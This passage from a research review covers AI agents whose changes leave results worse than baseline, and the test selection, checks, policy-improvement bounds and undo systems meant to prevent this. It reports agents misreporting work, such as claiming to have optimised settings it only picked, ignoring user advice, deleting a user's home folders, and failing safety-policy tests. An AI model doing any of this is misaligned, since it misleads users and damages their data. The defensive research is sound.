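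Changing several settings at once seems to be another cause of scores below the baseline. On the task where Gemma2-2B kept submitting the starting settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first changed four settings at once, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.2%. It then went back to the original settings, raised only the learning rate, and reached 83.8%. One further change raised accuracy to 85.2%, and the agent kept those settings for the remaining runs. Qwen3-32B also began with several changes at once and fell to 79.4%. It recovered to 83.8% in the same way but then stopped looking for improvements.

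Several of the failures in *IDA-Bench* began when an agent went ahead without waiting for the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished one analysis before the user could suggest better settings. It also rejected the user's advice to process two kinds of text feature separately, and submitted predictions from an earlier model. DeepSeek-R1 submitted a simple median as its prediction in the first round of one task and never changed its approach, although the user kept supplying information that could have improved it.

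Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, asked the user to confirm one step after another, sometimes until it reached the limit of 30 rounds and failed the task. This wastes the user's time, but it doesn't leave behind bad predictions that somebody might rely on.

Clearer instructions helped in part. The researchers replaced the usual simulated user with one that revealed precise steps, and tested DeepSeek-V3 on about 20 of the tasks. It reached the human result on roughly 40% of them, compared with 24% on the full set. But with more steps to follow, it also failed to deliver valid predictions more often and took nearly twice as long.

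Agents also acted on assumptions they could have checked. When a piece of code stopped halfway through, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes carried on as if all of it had run, so the next piece relied on data that didn't exist. DeepSeek-R1 once submitted predictions for only the first 20 rows of a dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have optimised a model's settings when it had simply picked some, so a user who believed the claim would have no reason to look for a better model.

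Agents doing the research tasks of Garikaparthi and colleagues could check whether they were behind, because the instructions listed the older methods' scores and the agents could run the scoring script at any time. The researchers still found that the GPT-5 agent was impatient, was too confident in weak ideas, managed its time badly and had trouble keeping track of parallel experiments. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours. Part of the problem was that a long run can produce more text than the model can take in at once.

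Many operations in Scorch share the same internal code, so a small mistake can affect many of them. A new feature may require a change to the code that decides the order of a calculation, and an error there can break dozens of operations outside the request. The 31 tasks that both of the strongest agents failed mostly involved changes of this kind or unusually complicated data formats. Yan and Kjolstad conclude that the agents are better at adding an operation that fits the existing structure than at changing that structure.

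## Giving the agent better information before it acts

An agent that changes one part of a program often can't tell which other parts depend on it. Running every existing test would reveal much of the damage, but can take too long in a large codebase. Running only the tests near the changed file misses dependent code elsewhere. Alonso and colleagues built a tool called TDAD (test-driven agentic development) to identify which tests the agent should run.

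### How TDAD chooses the tests

TDAD reads a Python codebase without running it and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. The links record which file contains each function, which functions call each other, which files import each other, which classes inherit from others, and which tests exercise which code. The test links are the hardest to find because projects organise their tests in different ways. TDAD matches tests to code mainly by name, pairing `test_parser.py` with `parser.py`, and uses the folder structure to choose when several files match.

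When files change, TDAD looks for four kinds of connection between them and the tests, and scores each one:

$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{weight} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}.$$

The weight depends on the kind of connection, and the confidence on how reliable the link is.

| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test exercises it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
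| The test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The test reaches it through one to three function calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

When a test has several connections, TDAD keeps the highest score. It then selects up to 50 tests, in three tiers of priority. The scores are rules of thumb and don't estimate the chance that a test will fail.

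The agent receives a text file, the test map, which lists the related test files for each source file, instead of the graph itself. It also receives 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the map for related tests, run them and repair any failures. TDAD reads the code without running it, so it misses connections that arise only while the program is running.

### Fewer broken tests, but as many harmful patches

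Alonso and colleagues compared three versions of an agent on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first had its usual instructions. The second also had instructions for test-driven development, which means writing a test before the fix. The third had all of these instructions and the test map. All three used a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open-weight model, on consumer hardware.

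| | Plain agent | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it fixed the bug | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks on which it broke an existing test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Tasks on which its patch did neither | 29 | 19 | 20 |
| Tasks with an empty patch | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

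With the map, the agent broke 72% fewer tests, but the number of tasks on which it broke at least one fell only from 26 to 25. No patch in any condition both fixed its bug and broke a test, so each of those patches did damage without fixing the bug. Measured against the starting version, the negative-score ratio was therefore about 26% for the plain agent and 25% for the other two, not counting harm the tests didn't detect.

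The two measures differ because of a few tasks. Alonso and colleagues list the broken tests for five tasks with severe damage, and subtracting those tests from the totals gives the figures for the other 95 tasks.

| Task (number of existing tests) | Plain agent | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 (322) | 322 | 4 | 12 |
| astropy-8872 (80) | 80 | 80 | empty patch |
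| django-13089 (352) | 4 | 352 | empty patch |
| django-11532 (148) | empty patch | 148 | empty patch |
| django-11299 (103) | empty patch | 103 | empty patch |
| The other 95 tasks | 156 | 112 | 143 |

The agent with the map broke 407 fewer tests than the plain agent. Of these, 310 came from one task in Astropy, an astronomy library, and 84 came from two tasks on which the agent with the map submitted nothing. Only 13 came from all the other tasks, where the plain agent broke 1.8% of tests and the agent with the map broke 1.7%.

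Acting less often therefore accounts for at least 84 of the 407, or 21%. The share could be as high as 240, or 59%, if the plain agent's other 156 broken tests were all on tasks where the agent with the map submitted nothing. That seems unlikely, because all 143 of the tests that the agent with the map broke would then have to be on tasks where the plain agent broke none.

On the Astropy task, the agent did submit a patch, which was far less damaging. But an agent with the test-first instructions and no map broke even fewer tests, only 4, so the map may not have been the reason. Each agent produced only one patch for the task, and the plain agent might also have avoided the damage on a second attempt.

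Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent abstained more often when the map showed a high risk. But the test-first agent, which had no map, left 25 patches empty, compared with 26 for the agent with the map, so the extra instructions are a more likely cause. The additional empty patches also didn't prevent much harm. Compared with the plain agent, the agent with the map had 12 more empty patches, 2 fewer fixes, 1 fewer harmful patch and 9 fewer patches that neither fixed anything nor did harm.

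### What the instructions did without the map

Without the map, the test-first instructions raised the number of broken tests from 562 to 799. Alonso and colleagues suggest this happened because the long instructions may have taken up space that a small model needed for the code, and because the agent attempted more ambitious fixes that touched more files.

Most of the increase comes from three tasks in Django, a framework for building websites. The test-first agent broke all 603 existing tests on these tasks, while the plain agent broke 4 and submitted nothing on two of the tasks. On the 95 tasks outside the list, the test-first agent broke the fewest tests of the three agents. The experiment shows that such instructions can go badly wrong on individual tasks, but it is weak evidence that they make damage more common.

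A follow-up on 25 tasks used a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in a different harness. With TDAD, the agent submitted 17 patches instead of 10 and fixed 8 bugs instead of 6. It broke no tests with or without TDAD. The map seems to have helped the agent find its way around the code, so it submitted patches more often. However, finding no harmful patches among 17 is still consistent with a true rate as high as 18%. The agent also failed on two tasks that it solved without TDAD, which Alonso and colleagues attribute to random variation.

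A map can only point to tests that exist and that the agent can run. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents long series of requests on the same codebase. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where an agent broke a protected test, the agent had never seen the broken tests, which were hidden tests from an earlier request.

### Skills that help on average

Skills can include scripts and examples as well as written advice. The baseline for testing them is the unaided agent.

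*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at NVIDIA of 58 skills in production use, with four agent harnesses. Each task ran once with the skill available and once without it, with the same model, tools and other skills. Of the 947 pairs with a score for both runs, 689 were better with the skill, 171 were equal and 87 were worse, so the negative-score ratio over pairs is 9.2%.

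The score behind this ratio favours the skills. It averages six measures, and only two of them, accuracy and whether the agent reached the user's goal, concern the result. Another checks whether the agent opened the expected skill and ran its script, which an agent without the skill can't do. If a skill raises that measure by 0.6 and lowers both result measures by 0.2, the overall score still rises by 0.03, so the pair counts as an improvement. An agent with a skill can also get a better answer but waste so many steps that its overall score falls. On the two result measures alone, the average gain was 0.18, compared with 0.21 on all six.

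Kevin and colleagues read the records of the negative cases and found two kinds of cause. In some cases, the run itself was unstable. For example, one set of runs with a skill produced no scored result, while the runs without it finished normally. In the others, the skill made the agent behave worse. The agent opened the skill, or tried to, and then gave a cut-off answer, skipped a check or made extra tool calls that didn't improve the result. The researchers don't report how many of the 87 pairs had each kind of cause. Some of the 87 are probably ordinary variation, since Xu and colleagues found in *Delivered, Not Used* that rerunning an unchanged agent also makes some results worse.

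An owner can't easily spot a harmful skill by reading it. Kevin and colleagues scored 62 of the skills with a set of fixed rules and with a language model as judge, and neither score correlated usefully with how much the skill helped. One public skill passed all 11 of its written checks and produced a fully correct final answer in a single test run, but it left a planted secret key in an intermediate file.

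In *EconSkills* (2026), which tests agents that look up economic data on live websites, a skill matched to the task also raised the average success rate, from 41.0% to 49.3%. Of 300 pairs of runs, 46 changed from failure to success and 21 (7%) from success to failure. The overall gain is too large to plausibly be chance.

Part of any effect may come from giving the agent more text to read, whatever its content. *SkillCenter* (2026) can separate the effect of length from the effect of content because it also tests agents with irrelevant skills of the same length.

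### Advice that is wrong for the agent

The same skill can help one agent and harm another. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a skill written around a strong agent raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on spreadsheet tasks from 15.5% to 25.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. By Kallus's formula, that drop means at least 8.5% of runs got worse, if the two rates are exact. The suggested reason is that the skill leaves out steps the strong agent takes without being told, so a weaker agent follows the written steps and misses the rest. Adapting the skill to the weaker agent gave better results than the original in all eight combinations of agent and benchmark.

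*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested deliberately wrong advice on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of apps. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills. Both skills in a pair covered the same subject, but one gave a correct rule and the other an incorrect rule. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones.

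With only 30 tasks, these rates correspond to about 7, 12 and 6 successes. The agent completed about one fewer task with the harmful skills than with no skills, which could easily be chance. It also had few successes to lose, because it already failed more than three-quarters of the tasks without skills. Wang and colleagues report only the totals, so the number of tasks that went from success to failure could be anywhere from 0 to 7 with the useful skills, and from 1 to 7 with the harmful ones.

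### Advice that the agent writes for itself

An agent's memory may hold full records of what the agent did on earlier tasks, or rules inferred from those records. Wang and colleagues compared these choices using three models in three simulated environments: household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. Their own method stores only the records, writes guidance for the current task when this seems useful, and discards that guidance afterwards.

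Averaged over the nine combinations, the success rate was about 41% for an agent without memory, 49.0% with stored rules, 53.5% with stored records and 59.9% with temporary guidance. Every kind of memory raised the average, but some individual results were much worse than with no memory. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household tasks fell from 29.3% to 7.2% with ExpeL, an earlier method that extracts rules from past runs. Compared with no memory, ExpeL was worse in three of the nine combinations, and stored records were better in all nine.

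In a more direct test, the researchers varied only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks or discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four combinations they tried. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in stored rules can recur. A wrong rule leads the agent to act badly, the agent stores the record of that run, and it later infers the same wrong rule from the record. Deleting the original rule would then not prevent this. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves. But they labelled a rule as suspect if runs that used it succeeded less often, which could mean that the agent used it on harder tasks.

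Screening new skills gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each skill before the agent stored it, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the agent also received temporary guidance, adding the approved skills lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Skills that models rewrite without feedback

Developers often ask a language model to update or shorten a skill without testing the new version. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what this does to skills written by experts. Each of six models rewrote the skills 30 times in a row, with instructions to find problems and improve the text but no tasks or results to learn from. An agent based on the same model then used the rewritten skills.

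On SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks ranging from office work to natural science, the average success rate fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% with the rewritten ones. About half of the loss came with the first rewrite. In repeated runs of GPT-5.6-Luna, the success rate fell by about 13 points. Over sixteen attempts at each task, it solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skills but never with the rewritten ones, while the reverse was true of only 2 tasks.

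These losses are relative to the original skill, so they don't show whether a rewritten skill is worse than none. Guo and colleagues compared rewritten skills with no skill on two sets of questions. On logic questions, accuracy with the rewritten skills fell back to the level without a skill. On medical calculations, accuracy was 81.1% without a skill, 89.7% with the original and 78.7% with the rewritten one, so the rewritten skill was slightly worse than none.

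When the models rewrote the expert's skill, they mostly kept what they would have written anyway and dropped what only the expert had supplied. The researchers found this by asking each model to write ten skills of its own on the same subject, without seeing the expert's. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code. After 30 rewrites, 84% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills had survived, compared with 23% of the items that appeared in none.

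Guo and colleagues then put lost items back into the rewritten skills, after removing any altered versions of them.

| Success rate or accuracy | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With the expert-only items restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With the other lost items restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
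| With all lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, adding back the expert-only items recovered 8.8 points, or 60% of the loss, while adding back the other lost items recovered 4.4. Conversely, deleting expert-only items from the original skills lowered success by an average of 4.6 points across two models, while deleting about the same number of words from the other items made almost no difference.

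Rewriting did the most damage to the rules that customer-service agents follow for airline bookings and retail orders. After 30 rewrites, GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate on the tasks fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. An agent with incomplete rules can grant a refund it should have refused, but the success rates don't show how many failures were of this kind.

Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the expert's text unchanged and marking the items the model wouldn't have written itself. Success on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.1 points (equivalent to one task) to 12.6.

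### Showing the agent fewer skills

Success rates alone can't show whether information reduced losses or only added gains. *SkillsVote* (2026) reports the two separately for a system that, before each task, shows the agent only the skills likely to be relevant. The researchers tested it on a set of hard command-line tasks, running each five times. The gains and losses below are in percentage points of the mean success rate, measured against the agent without skills, and correspond to $pG$ and $qL$ in the formula for the mean score.

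| Skill library | Gains and losses with the whole library | Gains and losses with recommended skills |
|---|---|---|
| Built up during the test | +3.3 and −6.7 | +6.0 and −6.0 |
| Built beforehand | +11.3 and −3.3 | +15.3 and −2.0 |

Recommendation reduced the losses in both cases, and the gains rose too, so the agent was not just doing less. This is the best evidence here that information can prevent harm, although the reductions are small and the number of tasks made worse may not have changed. Matched skills and stored records raised the average, but there is no good evidence that they made bad results rarer. TDAD's map greatly reduced the number of broken tests but barely reduced the number of harmful patches. Most of the harmful information was advice that nobody had tested with the agent that would use it, such as skills written for a stronger agent, rules the agent inferred for itself,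 and skills rewritten without feedback.

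## Checking changes and undoing the harmful ones

Better information makes harmful changes less likely but can't rule them out. An owner can also test each change the agent makes and keep the starting version unless the test shows the new one is better. A harmful change that is rejected then scores zero instead of negative.

Suppose that of every 100 changes an agent proposes, 50 would help, 30 would do harm and 20 would make no difference. Without a check, the negative-score ratio is 30%. A check that stops 80% of the harmful changes lets 6 of the 30 through. If it also stops 10% of the helpful ones, 45 of the 50 remain. The ratio falls from 30% to 6%, and the share of tasks improved falls from 50% to 45%.

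An agent that declined four tasks in five at random would also have a ratio of 6%, but it would improve only 10% of the tasks. The check does much better because it is eight times as likely to stop a harmful change as a helpful one. It prevents 24 losses for every 5 gains it blocks, so it raises the mean score unless the average gain is more than 4.8 times the average loss.

In Huai and colleagues' machine-learning experiments, the six online models had 49 negative scores. Going back to the starting settings after a worse result would have turned all of them into zeros, according to the benchmark's measurements. Kimi-2.6's mean score would have risen from 0.11 to about 0.28.

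The result also depends on what the agent does after a rejection. Suppose the check in the first example also stops every change that makes no difference, and the agent keeps trying until a change passes. Each attempt has a 45% chance of getting a helpful change through and a 6% chance of getting a harmful one through. If the attempts are independent, the agent eventually improves 88% of tasks and makes 12% worse, nearly double the rates for a single attempt.

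### How good the check is

The 80% and 10% rates in the example are invented, and an owner has to measure them for a real check. For code, the check is usually the existing tests or a subset of them, such as the one TDAD selects, and it misses any damage that those tests can't detect.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured these error rates for several checks on a customer-service agent. They work on a platform that revises agents automatically, so a check often decides whether a revision goes live without anybody reading it. They scored 80 recorded runs on 20 airline tasks, using every check that applied to each run. They compared the results mainly with those of a program that tests whether the final database matches the correct one.

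| Check | Bad runs it passed | Good runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 10% | 21% |
| Comparison with a reference list of actions | 21% | 12% |
| Approving everything | 100% | 0% |

If the same rates applied to the 100 proposed changes in the example, the judge would cut the negative-score ratio to 3% and leave 40% of tasks improved. The comparison of actions would give a ratio of about 6% and leave about 44% of tasks improved. Judging a single run is easier than judging whether a change makes an agent better in general, so real checks on changes may well do worse.

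The judge's 10% is also very uncertain. The four runs that the judge wrongly passed were all attempts at the same task. Counting tasks instead of runs, Wang and Qi put the upper limit on the true rate at about 37%. They calculate that an owner would need to test a check on about 59 separate failing tasks, without a mistake, to show that it passes no more than 5% of bad results.

A check can also stop working without giving an error. The platform used a language model to score how varied a set of training examples was, with instructions to mark down sets in which a few tasks dominated. In one setting in live use, the model returned 0.250 on all 40 runs, however lopsided the set. The researchers tested 37 configurations at four levels of imbalance. Nine gave the same score at every level, and all nine used the smallest of the three judge models.

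Wang and Qi recommend testing this by deleting from the input whatever the check is supposed to measure and seeing whether the score changes. They also found that a numerical rule worked where a general instruction had failed. When they told the judge to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, it did so in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it never scored that low on the same inputs.

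### A limit on the chance of a worse result

Even an accurate check can accept a worse version that happened to do well in the test. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have developed a stricter rule that accounts for luck. They call a way of choosing actions a policy, and the problem of replacing one safely safe policy improvement.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm then guarantees that the chance of returning a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$. If the minimum is the performance of the current policy, the rule is

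$$\text{adopt the new policy only if } \rho_-(\text{new}) > \rho(\text{current}),$$

where $\rho(\text{current})$ is the current policy's performance and $\rho_-(\text{new})$ is a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance. The method of calculating the bound puts it above the true performance with probability at most $\delta$. If the bound fails to clear the current performance, the current policy stays.

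For example, suppose the current policy earns 100 points on average. One candidate is estimated to earn 112, but with so little data that its lower bound is 97. Another is estimated to earn 106, with a lower bound of 101. The rule rejects the first and accepts the second, because only the second has a lower bound above 100.

The rule also rejects many real but small improvements. If a measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points and the baseline is known exactly, the 95% lower bound is 3.3 points below the measured value, so a new version must measure more than that much above the baseline to be accepted. Averaging four measurements reduces this margin to 1.6 points, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.8.

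If an owner applies the rule separately to each task with $\delta$ = 5%, the expected negative-score ratio is at most 5%, however bad the proposals are. The share of accepted changes that do harm can be much higher. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are slightly harmful and 10 are helpful, and the rule accepts 4 of the harmful proposals and 8 of the helpful ones. The negative-score ratio over all tasks is then 4%, but a third of the 12 accepted changes are harmful.

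*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a way to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's expected performance from records of other policies, which avoids the harm that running a bad policy could do. The calculation uses importance sampling, which gives a recorded result more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions. It works poorly if the old policy rarely did what the new one would do.

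The guarantee holds only if the records come from the same kind of situation that the new policy will face, the reward includes whatever harm the owner cares about, and the bound itself is valid. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a less cautious version based on Student's t-test, which needs an extra assumption about the data.

The baseline can be uncertain too. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the rule to update a driving policy, and estimates the performance of both the current and new policies from the same test data. If the estimate for the current policy is too low by chance, the rule can accept a worse policy. A lower bound on the difference between the two policies would account for the errors in both estimates.

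The guarantee also covers only a policy's average performance, so a new policy can satisfy it and still make many individual tasks worse. Baseline bootstrapping partly addresses this by requiring the new policy to copy the current one in each situation where the data are too uncertain, as *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) explains.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the upper limit on the error probability over $k$ rounds to $k\delta$, capped at 1. With $\delta$ = 5%, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in ten rounds could be as high as 50%, and at twenty rounds the limit reaches 100%, so no guarantee remains. An owner who expects ten rounds and wants an overall limit of 5% can set $\delta$ to 0.5% in each.

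### Transactions in STRATUS

During an outage, there may be no time for repeated tests, and the only place to try a repair may be the live system. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent try a repair and undoes it if the system gets worse. Its four agents look after a cloud service, an application whose parts run on many machines in a data centre. One agent detects faults, one diagnoses them, one tries repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail.

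The repair agent works in transactions. A transaction is a sequence of up to 20 commands that the system keeps or undoes as a whole. STRATUS records the state before the first command, runs the sequence, and then compares the severity of the problem before and after. The severity of a state $s$ is

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of alerts, $|V|$ is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), $|L|$ is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

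If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one example from Chen, Pan and colleagues, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program and the severity climbs from 15 to 24 to 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15.

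The researchers call the resulting property "transactional no-regression". Suppose the severity is 15 when STRATUS detects the fault. Each transaction either doesn't raise the severity or returns the system to its earlier state, so the severity is still at most 15 after any number of transactions.

The proof assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time and that an undo restores the recorded state exactly. The 20-command limit restricts how long the system can go without a check. To make exact undo more realistic, STRATUS rejects irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen, Pan and colleagues accept that perfect undo is still difficult for an application's own data and for anything involving outside systems.

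The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading it. On a live service, the original fault may spread during that time, so the severity can rise above 15 even if no agent changes anything. And because the baseline is the state at detection, an agent that hinders a natural recovery can still satisfy the property, as can one that takes no action.

Severity also leaves out some kinds of harm. Deleted customer records raise it only if they trigger an alert. In the first example, users can encounter errors while severity is temporarily at 18, even though the transaction ends well.

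### What undoing and retrying achieved

Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks that inject faults into working cloud systems. With GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab (69%), while the best other agent using the same model repaired 46%. On ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), while the benchmark's own agent repaired 9%.

STRATUS's ITBench result probably overstates its ability. On eight of the problems, it restarted the failing parts one by one, which worked because the benchmark's injected faults disappear after a restart. The researchers note that restarting may not help with lasting faults such as wrong settings or broken hardware.

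To find out how much undoing contributed, they ran two reduced versions on the AIOpsLab problems.

| Version | Problems repaired (of 13) | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying from the state the last attempt left repaired only one more problem than a single attempt, while retrying from a restored state repaired seven more. Undo therefore gave the agent a fresh start for each new plan, as well as limiting its activity. The evidence is fairly weak because there were only 13 problems. If the full version repaired the same three problems as the version without undo, plus six others, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 32.

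These results count successful repairs, not systems that ended up worse than they started. Chen, Pan and colleagues argue that failed repairs make a system harder to save, and that other agents can leave it worse than they found it. The poor results without undo fit this explanation, but leftover changes could also have confused the agents on their next attempt without raising the severity. The results include no negative-score ratio, so the claim that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off rests on the proof and its assumptions.

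### Preparing the undo before the action

STRATUS lets only one agent at a time change the system. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when several agents make changes at once. In one test, an agent repaired three services that were running a faulty version of their software. A second agent, which was making a trial copy of one of these services, had read the version number just before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy had the faulty version and would have received customers' requests at the next release.

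CoAgent gives the agents a fixed order of priority and tells an agent when an earlier agent's change may affect its work. If changes land in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them. On ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, agents without coordination reached a correct final state in 13% of trials. CoAgent's success rate was within about 5 percentage points of the rate when the agents ran one after the other.

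This requires an undo for almost every change, and it is often too late to write one afterwards. Once an agent has deleted a database, for example, nothing in the system shows what the database contained. Each tool that changes the system therefore has three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the undo will need. For a database deletion, it copies the structure and all the rows.
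2. *Execute* makes the change.
3. *Reverse* is a script that restores the earlier state from the saved material.

The order of reversal matters when agents build on each other's work. Suppose one agent raises the number of copies of a service from 3 to 5, and a second agent adds 2 more. Undoing the first agent's change by resetting the number to 3 would also remove the second agent's 2 copies. CoAgent avoids this by undoing the later change first.

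Some actions can't be undone. An agent can't unsend an email to an outside address, and Lyu and colleagues put payments in the same category. CoAgent marks the tools for these actions as unrecoverable and blocks them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This prevents an earlier agent's work from making an email out of date after it's sent, but CoAgent doesn't check whether sending the email is a good idea.

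The researchers also tested whether a separate agent could write such tools as they were needed. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them could change the system, and all 12 had a reverse script that ran. The agent with these tools passed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that typed its own commands. But Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the list of tools, which gave the agent ideas about what to check. For example, it compared network ports after seeing a tool for listing them. The test shows that undo scripts are practical to produce, but it doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

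### Holding changes back until a check

Another way to deal with actions that can't be undone is to delay them until the end of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with software that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a separate copy of the workspace. It holds emails and other outgoing messages in an outbox. Cordon then checks the whole task and either applies the file changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

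Checking the whole task can reveal problems that don't appear in any single action. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace the message back to the log.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to lead an agent to break a safety policy, for example by leaking a secret or deleting many files. A plain agent broke the policy in all 45. Cordon stopped every violation, while defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14, detected 5 only after the damage was done, and missed 26.

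All of those tasks contained a violation, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. Results on ordinary tasks are better evidence that Cordon is selective. On a part of τ-bench, the success rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference the researchers treat as random variation. On a part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the agents with and without Cordon both passed every task. The figure of 45 doesn't translate directly into a negative-score ratio, because a policy violation doesn't always produce a result below the baseline. For example, somebody may have good reason to delete hundreds of files.

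In a separate test, the researchers made five kinds of bad change to a workspace, undid each one, and checked whether the work could continue. They repeated each case three times and compared Cordon with Git, the standard tool for keeping versions of code.

| Method of undoing | Leftover differences (median) | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
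| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and Git reset bring back only the files that Git was already tracking, so any new files the agent created remain. Git clean removes those, but it didn't fix the case where the agent had changed file permissions. An owner who relies on Git alone may therefore wrongly believe that the old version is back.

Cordon can only guarantee reversal for actions taken through tools it controls. If an agent uses an unsupported plugin, or a tool with effects that Cordon can't observe, Cordon can block or record the action but may not be able to reverse it.

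### Undo in everyday use

STRATUS, CoAgent and Cordon all did well in tests that their own developers ran. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, notes that most of the evidence for such practices comes from code repositories and test systems. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for evidence from real use in a survey of 50 systems: 26 harnesses for coding agents, 12 platforms that run agents for long periods, and 12 research systems.

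Hapuarachchi searched public sources for cases where someone had used a recovery method on real work, counting at most one case per method per system. Of the 128 cases, 19 ended in full recovery, 54 in partial recovery and 45 in failure, and 10 were unclear. Undoing the agent's changes led to full recovery in 1 of 15 cases, and resuming from a saved point did in 1 of 27. Logs of the agent's actions led to full recovery in 7 of 25 cases and never failed outright, because they helped people find and repair the damage themselves.

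The survey shows that undo can fail in several ways, but its figures don't measure how often it does. In 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was a problem report on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and people seldom file a report when an undo works. Language models did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label against its source.

Undoing an agent's changes can itself leave a user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. One person used the undo command in Aider, a coding agent, to remove a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. Asking for approval doesn't always prevent harm either. A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for an installation that had got stuck, and the agent then deleted their home folders.

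Nobody had reported using a recovery guarantee from any of the 12 research systems in real operation. None of the 38 harnesses and platforms offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems, such as by cancelling an order the agent had placed. They relied on preventing such effects and restoring local files.

### Saved copies and lasting effects

An owner who has kept no copy of the old version may ask a language model to reverse the change. Wang and Qi compared this with restoring a saved copy. They revised the instructions of an airline customer-service agent, undid the revision in one of the two ways, and measured the share of tasks that had the same outcome as before the revision. Because outcomes vary from run to run, they also compared two sets of runs of an unchanged agent.

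| Way of undoing the revision | Same outcome after the undo | Same outcome with no change at all |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the saved instructions | 95% | 95% |
| Writing new instructions to reverse the change | 75%, 83% and 90% | 98% |

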